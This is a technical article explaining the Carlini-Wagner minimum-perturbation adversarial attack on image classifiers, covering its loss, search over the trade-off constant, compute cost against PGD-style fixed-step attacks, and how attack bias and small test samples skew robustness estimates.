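# Carlini-Wagner minimum-perturbation attacks: their cost, and what testing on few samples does to robustness estimates

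## What a smallest adversarial perturbation measures

The Carlini-Wagner attack is an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested it against defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image. Researchers also use the attack to measure the distance from an input to the nearest error, which is the size of the smallest change. A single image can take tens of thousands of gradient computations, so many evaluations use 1,000 images or fewer. The resulting robustness estimate may be wrong because the search missed the smallest change or, separately, because the chosen images differ from the rest.

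### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image, represented as a list of pixel intensities between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), and returns one class from a fixed list. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and −1 become about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The softmax never changes the order of the classes, so whether the classifier errs depends only on the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest of the others. If the first class is correct in this example, the gap is 1, and the classifier errs once the gap falls below zero.

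The gradient of that gap is a list with one entry per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the gap grows as that value rises. If the entry for some pixel is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 widens the gap by about 0.03, and darkening it by the same amount narrows the gap by about 0.03. A gradient-based attack shifts the pixels in the direction that narrows the gap, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats. Each round needs a forward pass through the network to get the logits and a backward pass to get the gradient, and the number of passes is a common measure of how much computation an attack needs. This assumes the attacker has full access to the network, which is the usual assumption when measuring robustness.

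*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image altered very slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. An untargeted attack on an image of a cat succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong class the attacker chose in advance, such as "truck". The nearest untargeted error is therefore the nearest of all the targeted ones. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted search as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted search towards every wrong class and keeping the closest result, which takes nine searches per image when there are ten classes.

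### The size of a change

"Smallest" needs a ruler, and the field uses several. Take an image of four pixels and the change δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed: 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4.

A perturbation's size in one norm does not determine its size in another, so a distance means little unless the evaluator names the norm. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) sets out the inequalities that link them. For a list of n numbers, the L2 norm is at least the L∞ norm and at most √n times as large, so the two can differ widely in high dimensions. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, or about 0.03, gives a change with an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 1.74. Changing a single value from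 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 in both. The first change is therefore larger in L2 but much smaller in L∞. None of these norms matches human eyesight well.

### Two ways to pose the problem

A minimum-perturbation attack, the family to which Carlini-Wagner belongs, tries to solve this problem for each image x:

*minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the classifier giving x + δ a wrong class and every pixel of x + δ staying between 0 and 1.*

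Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem of finding the smallest adversarial perturbation with the L2 norm and a chosen target class, and noted that it is hard to solve exactly in general. Carlini and Wagner approach it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term that shrinks as the model gets closer to misclassifying the input.

A fixed-step attack starts from the other end. The evaluator first chooses a perturbation limit ε, and the attack then takes a set number of gradient steps on this problem:

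*maximise the classifier's loss at x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the same pixel range.*

The loss is any function that grows as the classifier approaches an error. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formulates the problem this way. For each image, the result is whether the attack found an error within ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls the two families MinNorm and FixedBudget.

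The minimal distance of an image is the value of ‖δ‖ at the exact solution of the first problem. If the classifier misclassifies the original image, the distance is 0. For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the distance if we ignore the limits on pixel values. Suppose the gap is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 and the image is (0.6, 0.8), where the gap is 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and has length 5, so the nearest boundary point in L2 is 1/5 = 0.2 away, at (0.48, 0.64). In L∞, the distance is 1/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.143. No such formula exists for deep networks, because the gradient changes from point to point and the boundary is curved.

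### The usual test images

Three image datasets appear throughout the literature. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes such as ships and frogs, and the ImageNet classification task uses photographs in 1,000 classes.

| | Image size | Values per image | Images for evaluation | Common limits ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10,000 (test set) | L∞: 0.1 or 0.3 |
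| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10,000 (test set) | L∞: 8/255; L2: 0.5 |
| ImageNet | varies; often cropped to 224×224, colour | 150,528 after the crop | 50,000 (validation set) | L∞: 4/255 |

The CIFAR-10 test set holds exactly 1,000 randomly selected images of each class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The limits in the last column are conventions. Those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are the ones on the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up in *RobustBench* to compare robust models. A change within such a limit, ε, is meant to leave the picture's true class unchanged.

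### From a list of distances to a robustness curve

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of all tested images that the classifier gets right under every change of size up to ε. It equals the share of those images whose minimal distance exceeds ε.

Take five images with invented L2 distances of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4. The classifier misreads the first one without any help.

| Limit ε | Images with a larger distance | Robust accuracy |
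|---|---|---|
| from 0 to just under 0.3 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| from 0.3 to just under 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| from 0.6 to just under 0.9 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| from 0.9 to just under 1.4 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 1.4 and above | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The last column, plotted against ε, is the robustness curve. It starts at the ordinary accuracy, 80%, and drops by 20 percentage points at each distance in the list. The same list gives the average distance, 0.64, which is also the area under the curve, and the median, 0.6. A fixed-step attack run at ε = 0.5 would give only the 60% figure, and measuring robustness at ε = 1 would require another run. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) prefer to measure robustness with minimum-perturbation attacks for this reason.

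Papers use slightly different conventions. Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed the name "robustness curve", plot error against ε instead of accuracy, so their curve rises. Some evaluations leave out images that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation. In the example, this would raise the average distance from 0.64 to 0.8 without any change to the model.

The whole curve of robust accuracy against ε matters because two models' curves can cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several CIFAR-10 models, including one trained on attacked images (adversarial training) and one trained with a robust loss. At an L∞ limit of 1/255, the adversarially trained model had the higher robust accuracy, 62% against 57%. Its accuracy was lower than the other model's at 4/255 (32% against 43%) and at 8/255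 (8% against 27%). An author could therefore have made either model look more robust by choosing ε. Yet of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, Risse and colleagues counted 12 that reported a single limit. The choice of ε still affects rankings. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, moved ε away from the leaderboard's value for L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by five places or more.

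### Why an attack can only overestimate robustness

The tables above assume that the minimal distances are known. In practice an attack estimates them, and any error in its estimate is an overestimate. If the attack finds an altered image at distance d that the classifier gets wrong, the true minimum is at most d. Every image that is truly robust at ε therefore also counts as robust in the measurement, perhaps along with some that are not, so robust accuracy computed from an attack is at least the true robust accuracy on the same images, at every ε. This also holds for fixed-step attacks, since an error that the attack misses counts as a success for the classifier.

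Suppose an attack on the five images returns distances of 0, 0.35, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.7, three of which are larger than the true distances. At ε = 0.7, the measured robust accuracy is 60%, but the true value is 40%. At ε = 1, both are 20%. An overestimated distance distorts robust accuracy only when ε falls between the true distance and the reported one, so agreement at one ε is weak evidence that the attack found the minimum distances. Every overestimate raises the average distance, which here goes from 0.64 to 0.75.

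It is hard to check how far the attack's distances are from the true minimum, because the exact minimum can't be computed for networks of practical size. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made the comparison on a deliberately tiny MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten images with nine wrong classes each, then narrowed down the true minimum with a formal verifier, a program that can prove that no error exists within a given distance. Under L∞, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The averages are close, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. The 38 cases also appear to be the easier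 ones, since the attack's average distance over all 90 was 0.063. The true minimum is unknown for the cases that timed out.

Weaker attacks can produce a much larger overestimate. Croce and Hein ran a set of four attacks on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they got a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Certified methods err the other way, because they prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave them out of their leaderboard because this bound is often far below the true value, especially for models whose training did not include certification.

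### Attack bias and sampling error

Attack bias is the overestimate of robustness that results when a search misses minima. It does not depend on how many images the evaluator tests. If a search overlooks the same share of errors on 100 images as on 10,000, it overestimates robustness equally on both.

Sampling error comes from the choice of images. An evaluator who sets a sample cap of 1,000 on CIFAR-10 leaves out nine tenths of the test set, and the 1,000 may happen to be easier or harder to attack than the rest. The two errors add up:

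*measured value − true value on all images = (measured − true, on the sample) + (true on the sample − true on all images).*

The first bracket is the attack bias, which for robust accuracy is zero or positive. The second is the sampling error, which can have either sign and averages to zero over many random draws. Suppose the true robust accuracy over all 10,000 test images is 50%. A random 1,000 might contain 480 images that are truly robust. If the attack misses 30 of the remaining 520, the evaluator reports 51%, which is close to the true value only because the sampling error of −2 points offsets most of the attack bias of +3 points. With an equally likely draw of 520 robust images and the same 30 misses, the two errors add and the evaluator reports 55%.

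In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) similarly contrast random disturbances with the worst case. Averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand random samples is often enough to estimate how a model handles random disturbances. This method doesn't work for the worst case, which requires a separate search for each image. Testing more images reduces the sampling error but not the attack bias, while searching longer on each image reduces the attack bias but not the sampling error. A confidence interval around the reported 55% would account for sampling error, but not for the 30 images on which the search failed.

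## 2013–2017: how the Carlini-Wagner attack searches

Gradient descent cannot solve the minimum-perturbation problem directly, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, and a yes-or-no condition has no useful gradient. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues avoided this by replacing the condition with a penalty. The Carlini-Wagner attack also uses a penalty but changes almost everything else in their method.

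### The L-BFGS attack

For an image x and a chosen target class, Szegedy and colleagues solve this problem:

*minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, target class), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.*

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the target class's probability, so it falls as that probability rises. They minimise the sum with a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel in range. L-BFGS is an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its most recent gradients. Each run uses one value of c, and a line search repeats the run with other values.

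In this formula c multiplies the distance, so a larger c keeps the image closer to the original. The closest successful adversarial image should therefore come from the largest c that still works, although Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest. Carlini and Wagner moved c to the other term, so the smallest c that works is the natural one to look for.

The method finds the exact minimum if the loss is convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the method only approximates the minimum, but it still produced an error on every image and every network tested. On a small MNIST network with two hidden layers, an average change of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, an L2 length of about 1.6) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise five times as large caused an error rate of only 5%.

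*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes the L-BFGS attack as reliable, but says that training on adversarial examples was not yet practical because the attack's optimisation required too much computation.

### A loss made from logits

The L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack also works towards one target class at a time. It minimises

*‖x′ − x‖² + c·f(x′), where f(x′) = max(highest logit of any other class − logit of the target class, −κ).*

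Here x′ is the altered image, and the distance is squared. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and −1 and the target is the third class. The highest other logit is 2, so f is 2 − (−1) = 3. As the attack changes the image, f falls, and it reaches 0 when the target's logit equals the highest other logit.

The confidence parameter κ sets the point at which f stops falling. At κ = 0, f is flat once the target class leads, and only the distance term still affects the search. At κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target class leads by 5 logits, which requires a larger change to the image. An evaluator who wants the smallest change therefore sets κ to 0. Larger values help make adversarial images that also work on other networks.

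Carlini (2016) asks users of the *nn robust attacks* code to supply a network without its softmax, because the loss is computed from logits. Supplying probabilities instead would bring back the problems that using logits avoids.

### Keeping the pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner wanted to use optimisers that have no built-in way of keeping pixels between 0 and 1, and they tried three remedies.

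- Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then cuts any value outside the range back to 0 or 1. This can go badly with optimisers that build up momentum, because the cut moves the image without correcting the momentum.
- Clipped gradient descent lets the values leave the range and clips them only inside the loss. A pixel that has drifted to 1.2 counts as 1, and so does 1.19, so the gradient there is zero and the pixel can get stuck.
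- A change of variables replaces each pixel with ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid pixel.

Carlini and Wagner adopted the third. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5 and w = 3 gives 0.9975. The drawback is that the curve flattens near the ends of the range, so a small change in w moves the pixel about a hundred times less at w = 3 than at w = 0.

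The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which scales the step for each variable by the recent size of its gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam converged much faster. In 92% of cases, it reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations. Carlini and Wagner still ran 10,000 iterations for each value of c when they compared loss functions.

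### The search over the trade-off constant

If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image doesn't change enough to cause an error. Carlini and Wagner say only that they choose c with a modified binary search. The details are in Carlini's *l2_attack.py* (2016), a public copy of the code with small later changes. The code multiplies c by ten after each failed search step until one succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. The default is nine search steps of 10,000 iterations each.

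A linear classifier with two classes shows what these steps do. If the gap at the original image is 1 and its gradient has length 2, the minimal distance is 1/2 = 0.5. Moving a distance d straight towards the boundary lowers the gap to 1 − 2d, so the objective is d² + c(1 − 2d) up to the boundary and d² beyond it. The slope of the first part is 2d − 2c, which is zero at d = c. If c is below 0.5, the descent therefore settles at d = c, short of the boundary, and the search step fails. It settles on the boundary, at d = 0.5, when c is 0.5 or more.

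Starting from c = 0.01, the nine search steps go as follows.

| Search step | c | Descent settles at | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.5 | yes |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.325 | no |
| 6 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | no |
| 7 | 0.494 | 0.494 | no |
| 8 | 0.522 | 0.5 | yes |
| 9 | 0.508 | 0.5 | yes |

The code's default starts at 0.001, which adds a failed step at the beginning, so its ninth step would be 0.522. The two classes tie on the boundary, and in practice the iterations land on both sides of it. The code checks the image at every iteration and, across all nine steps, keeps the one closest to the original that the network puts in the target class, so a poor late step can't replace a better earlier result.

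In this example, the third search step finds the answer, and the other six do not improve on it. Too large a c does no harm because the gradient points the same way everywhere, so the descent moves toward the nearest boundary point whatever the value of c. If it overshoots, the loss term drops to 0 and the distance term moves the image back.

The direction of a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes. With a large c, the first steps follow the direction that lowers the loss fastest and almost ignore the distance, so they may cross the boundary far from the original image. The distance term then pulls the image back along the boundary only to the nearest local minimum, which need not be the closest error. Carlini and Wagner saw this when they varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and although it always succeeded with c above 1, the perturbations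 were larger.

Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the shortest found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. The distance was still more than 5% too long in three cases out of ten, which is a reason to keep the closest adversarial image from all the search steps. These figures don't account for closer images that the descent missed at every c.

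Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that fixing c, instead of searching for it, speeds up the attack. The torchattacks library fixes c, with defaults of c = 1 and 50 iterations.

### Restarts and rounding

Even with a good c, the descent can miss the nearest adversarial example. Suppose an image sits at (0, 0) and has two wrong classes nearby. The gap to class A is 1 − x₁, so A is 1 away. The gap to class B is 1.2 − 3x₂, so B is only 0.4 away. An untargeted descent follows the smaller gap, which is A's at the start, so it never changes x₂ and gives a distance of 1. A targeted search towards B finds 0.4, so searching towards every wrong class is more accurate.

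Targeted searches have local minima too. To reduce the risk of getting stuck in one, Carlini and Wagner start the descent from several random points around the original image, inside a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest error found so far. In the example, an untargeted descent would also find the error at 0.4 if it started from a random point where B's gap is the smaller one.

The last stage rounds the result to produce an image file, in which every intensity is a whole number of steps of 1/255. Rounding can undo the misclassification because the attack's changes are so small. On CIFAR-10, the attack's average L2 distance to the nearest target class was 0.17. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is about 0.003 each, which is less than one step (0.0039). When rounding does undo the misclassification, Carlini and Wagner repair the image with a greedy search that changes one pixel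 value at a time, and they report that this never failed. All their success rates are for images after rounding.

The public copy of Carlini's L2 code has neither stage. It starts every search step from the original image and returns unrounded pixel values. Unmodified, it is a somewhat different attack from the one in the paper, and the distances it finds may not be achievable in any image file.

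### Seven losses compared

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit loss by experiment. They combined seven losses with the three ways of keeping pixels in range and ran every combination on 1,000 random instances, with 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each. They print the MNIST results and report that the losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average L2 distance with the tanh change of variables, and the success rate where it fell below 100%. For each image, the best case is the wrong class that was easiest to reach, the average case is a random wrong class, and the worst case is the wrong class that was hardest to reach.

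| Loss | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| f2: gap between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3: smoothed f2 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4: target probability's shortfall from 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5: logarithm of target probability | 1.97 | 3.58 | 6.42 |
| f6: gap between logits | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
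| f7: smoothed f6 | 1.96 | 3.53 | 6.20 |

The averages cover successful attacks only, which flatters the losses that often fail. In the worst case f2 seems to beat f6, with 2.93 against 6.03, but f2 succeeded on 18% of the instances, presumably the easy ones. (The distances also run higher than in the main results, where the same attack averages 1.76 for a random target on MNIST. The paper gives no reason, so these numbers are safer to compare with one another than with anything else.)

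Carlini and Wagner say the best and worst losses differ in quality by a factor of three, and call cross-entropy the worst. Their results support the first claim better than the second. With clipped gradient descent, f4 and f6 do differ by a factor of three (6.52 against 2.18 in the best case). But cross-entropy always succeeded, and its distances were only 25% to 29% longer than those of f6. The losses that did badly were the ones computed directly from probabilities.

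How the attack handled the pixel range mattered less. With f6, the tanh method and projected gradient descent gave almost equal distances, 1.94 and 1.95 in the best case and 3.47 and 3.41 in the average case. Clipping gave distances 12% to 24% longer than the tanh method's.

Carlini and Wagner explain that the bad losses do poorly because a single c has to balance the two terms all the way from the original image to the boundary. On a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, the target class's logit rises almost linearly; the correlation was above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve. With two classes and a logit gap of 14, that probability is about 0.0000008 and changes by roughly that much per unit of gap. At a gap of 0 it changes by 0.25 per unit, 300,000 times as fast. The attack needs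 an enormous c to move the image at all, and a little later the same c makes the loss term far outweigh the distance term. For f4, the average c was about a million. The logit gap does not have this flat region near the original image.

The explanation is only half convincing for cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient for f1 of about one millionth near the original image and one half near the adversarial one. That fits an attack that increases the loss for the correct class, since the gradient of that loss almost vanishes while the network is nearly certain, but not one that decreases the loss for the target class, where the logarithm keeps the gradient from vanishing at the start. The loss f5 is a logarithm of the target's probability, and it came within 2% of f6 in the best case. The printed formulas for f1 and f5 both contain errors (f5 takes the logarithm of a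 number that is never positive), so it is hard to tell which version of cross-entropy performed badly.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels. After each success, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed. It then permanently resets the least useful pixel to its original value. It stops when the L2 attack fails. Ranking pixels by the size of the change alone gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large.

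In the L0 attack, c starts very low and doubles after each failure. Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016) runs up to 1,000 iterations for each value of c and restores pixels in small groups to save time. Each round starts from the previous round's solution. The attack ends with a set of pixels it could not shrink further, though a different, smaller set may exist.

The gradient of the L∞ norm affects only the pixel that has changed most. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, gradient descent shrinks one change while the other grows, and then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Whenever all changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs the descent again from the last solution. At that rate, τ takes about 41 rounds to reach 0.013, the average L∞ distance to a random target on CIFAR-10.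 As in the L0 version, c doubles until a run succeeds.

### Results on ordinary networks

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. All three versions succeeded on every image and every target tested. The table compares average distances to the nearest target class.

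| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| L0 | JSMA, better variant | 17 | 20 | no success |
| L∞ | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| L∞ | iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |

DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest boundary and repeats. JSMA adds pixels to the changed set a few at a time, whereas the Carlini-Wagner version removes them. The iterative gradient sign attack changes every pixel by the same small amount at each step and stays within a limit ε. For this comparison, Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest ε at which it succeeded.

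The gains are large for L0 and L2. DeepFool's L2 perturbations were 1.6 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST, 5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times on ImageNet. However, the Carlini-Wagner attack typically took ten to a hundred times as long to run as earlier L2 attacks.

For L∞ the results are mixed. Carlini and Wagner's abstract calls their attacks "never worse" than earlier ones, but on CIFAR-10, with the easiest target, the iterative gradient sign attack found errors at an average distance of 0.0078, against 0.0092 for theirs. The most thorough attack of its day thus reported an average 18% longer than a simpler attack achieved on the same images. The threshold's jumps of 10% may explain some of this shortfall. The Carlini-Wagner attack did better with a random target (0.013 against 0.014) and with the hardest one (0.019 against 0.023). The two attacks tied at 0.004 on ImageNet,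 but this is weak evidence that they are equally good, because 0.004 is one brightness step, the smallest change that an image file can hold.

### Defensive distillation

The attack became known for defeating defensive distillation. This defence trains a first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T. It then trains a second network of the same shape, at the same temperature, on the first network's probabilities instead of the true labels. After training, the second network runs at T = 1. The defence's designers had reported that the success rate of JSMA on MNIST fell from 91% with training at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

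Training at T = 100 makes the logits about 100 times larger. In Carlini and Wagner's networks, the average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax saturates. Logits of 2, 1 and −1 give the first class a probability of 0.705, but logits of 200, 100 and −100 give it one that a computer rounds to exactly 1. The gradient then rounds to 0, so attacks that use the softmax output get no information about how to change the input.

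Multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't make the logit gap's gradient vanish, and it leaves the decision boundary where it was. In the linear example, the gap becomes 100 and the gradient's length becomes 200, so the minimal distance is still 0.5. The only change for the attack is that the smallest sufficient c falls from 0.5 to 0.005, and the search over c accounts for this.

All three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded every time on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The older L-BFGS attack also worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it their loss, which is good evidence that the saturated softmax, rather than real robustness, had stopped it. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax should also have made the fast gradient sign attack (the one-step version of iterative gradient sign) work again, but it didn't, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

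The 0.5% and 100% success rates are not quite comparable, because JSMA gives up after changing a set number of pixels, while Carlini and Wagner count a success however large the change. The distances are better evidence, and they are less one-sided. On MNIST, the average L2 distance to a random target rose from 1.76 without distillation to 2.2 with it. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, and the distance to the nearest target rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Carlini and Wagner say their L2 attack performs "slightly worse" on distilled networks, which understates the CIFAR-10 result, where the distances roughly doubled. But an average of 0.36 is still below 0.5, the limit now customary for L2 on CIFAR-10, so the defence was weak even by this measure. A higher temperature did not help either. On MNIST, the correlation between temperature and average distance was −0.05 across temperatures from 1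 to 100.

In a second test, Carlini and Wagner varied the confidence parameter, κ. They made adversarial images on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on another network, trained on the other half of the training data. As κ increased from 0 to 20, the share that the second network also misclassified rose to nearly 100%. When the second network was distilled, reaching that rate took κ = 40. An attacker could therefore defeat distillation without computing gradients on the distilled network.

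## 2016–2018: why the search is expensive next to fixed-step attacks

On its default schedule, the Carlini-Wagner attack may compute 90,000 gradients for one image and one target class, while a common fixed-step attack computes 20. Both take gradients of the same network, so the difference in running time comes almost entirely from the number of gradients.

### From one gradient to a few thousand

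*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the cheapest gradient-based attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes one gradient and then changes every pixel by the full limit ε, in whichever direction raises the loss for the correct class:

*x′ = x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss at x)*

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is 0). When the classifier is linear, this gives the best possible step under the L∞ norm. In the earlier example, the gap 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 was 1 at the original image, and lowering both values by ε reduces it by 7ε. The method therefore finds an error as soon as ε passes 1/7, which is the minimal distance.

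The same arithmetic shows why such a crude attack works on images. If the gradient has n entries of average size m, the step changes the gap by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

A deep network's gradient changes along the way, so one long step can miss errors that several short ones would find. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeat the step with a smaller size α and recompute the gradient each time:

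*x′ ← clip(x′ + α·sign(gradient of the loss at x′))*

Here "clip" keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Carlini and Wagner used this iterative gradient sign attack as a baseline. Kurakin and his co-authors set the step size α to one brightness level out of 255 and the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε also in brightness levels. That gives 10 gradients at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16, enough to reach the edge of the permitted region but few enough to keep the computation manageable.

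The attack needed so few gradients per image that they could run it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and they repeated this for every perturbation limit ε they tried between 2 and 128. At ε = 16, the whole run took a million gradients, while the default Carlini-Wagner schedule would allow 4.5 billion for the same images.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues start the iteration from a random point inside the region and call the method projected gradient descent, or PGD. Projection moves a point that has left the region to the nearest point inside it. For L∞, this is the clipping step above. For L2, it shortens the perturbation to length ε. With ε = 0.5, a change of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes (0.3, 0.4). Carlini and Wagner use the same name for one of their ways of keeping pixels valid, but their version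 only keeps pixels between 0 and 1 and doesn't limit the perturbation to ε.

Mądry and colleagues attacked networks that they had trained on PGD examples. The gradient counts below are steps multiplied by random starts.

| Dataset and limit | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | fast gradient sign | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
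| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | fast gradient sign | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

A fixed-step attack can therefore also require a lot of computation, depending on how many steps and starts the evaluator chooses. On MNIST, the strongest setting used 2,000 gradients per image. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because other settings did not lower the accuracy significantly.

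They also had evidence that more searching would gain little. For five images from each dataset, they started PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for any one image were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better solutions. The MNIST rows fit this less well, since going from one start to 20 exposed errors on another 2.8% of the images. A small difference in loss can decide whether an image close to the boundary counts as robust.

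Their tables also contain rows labelled "CW", with 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 steps and 94.0% on MNIST after 40. The attack in these rows is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss in place of cross-entropy. It doesn't search over c or minimise the distance, so a "CW" result in a robustness table can come from a fixed-step attack that used 30 gradient computations.

### The cost as a product

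The number of gradients in a Carlini-Wagner evaluation is at most

*inputs × target classes × search steps × iterations × restarts.*

An untargeted search counts as one target class, and a single starting point counts as one restart. With 9 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, the product grows as follows.

| Evaluation | Product | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step attack, 1,000 images | 1,000 × 1 × 1 × 20 × 1 | 20,000 |
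| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted, 1,000 images | 1,000 × 1 × 9 × 10,000 × 1 | 90 million |
| Carlini-Wagner, all 9 wrong classes, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 1,000 × 9 × 9 × 10,000 × 1 | 810 million |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 wrong classes, 1,000 ImageNet images | 1,000 × 100 × 9 × 10,000 × 1 | 9 billion |

Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 of ImageNet's wrong classes per image, citing efficiency. Their comparison of loss functions used more computation than the default, with 20 search steps, or up to 200,000 gradients for each target. Five random starting points would require five times the computation shown in any row of the table.

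The L0 and L∞ versions repeat the descent many times, which multiplies the computation, but starting each round from the previous solution avoids most of the increase. Carlini and Wagner report that both ran about as fast as the L2 attack with one starting point, except on ImageNet, where the L0 version was much slower.

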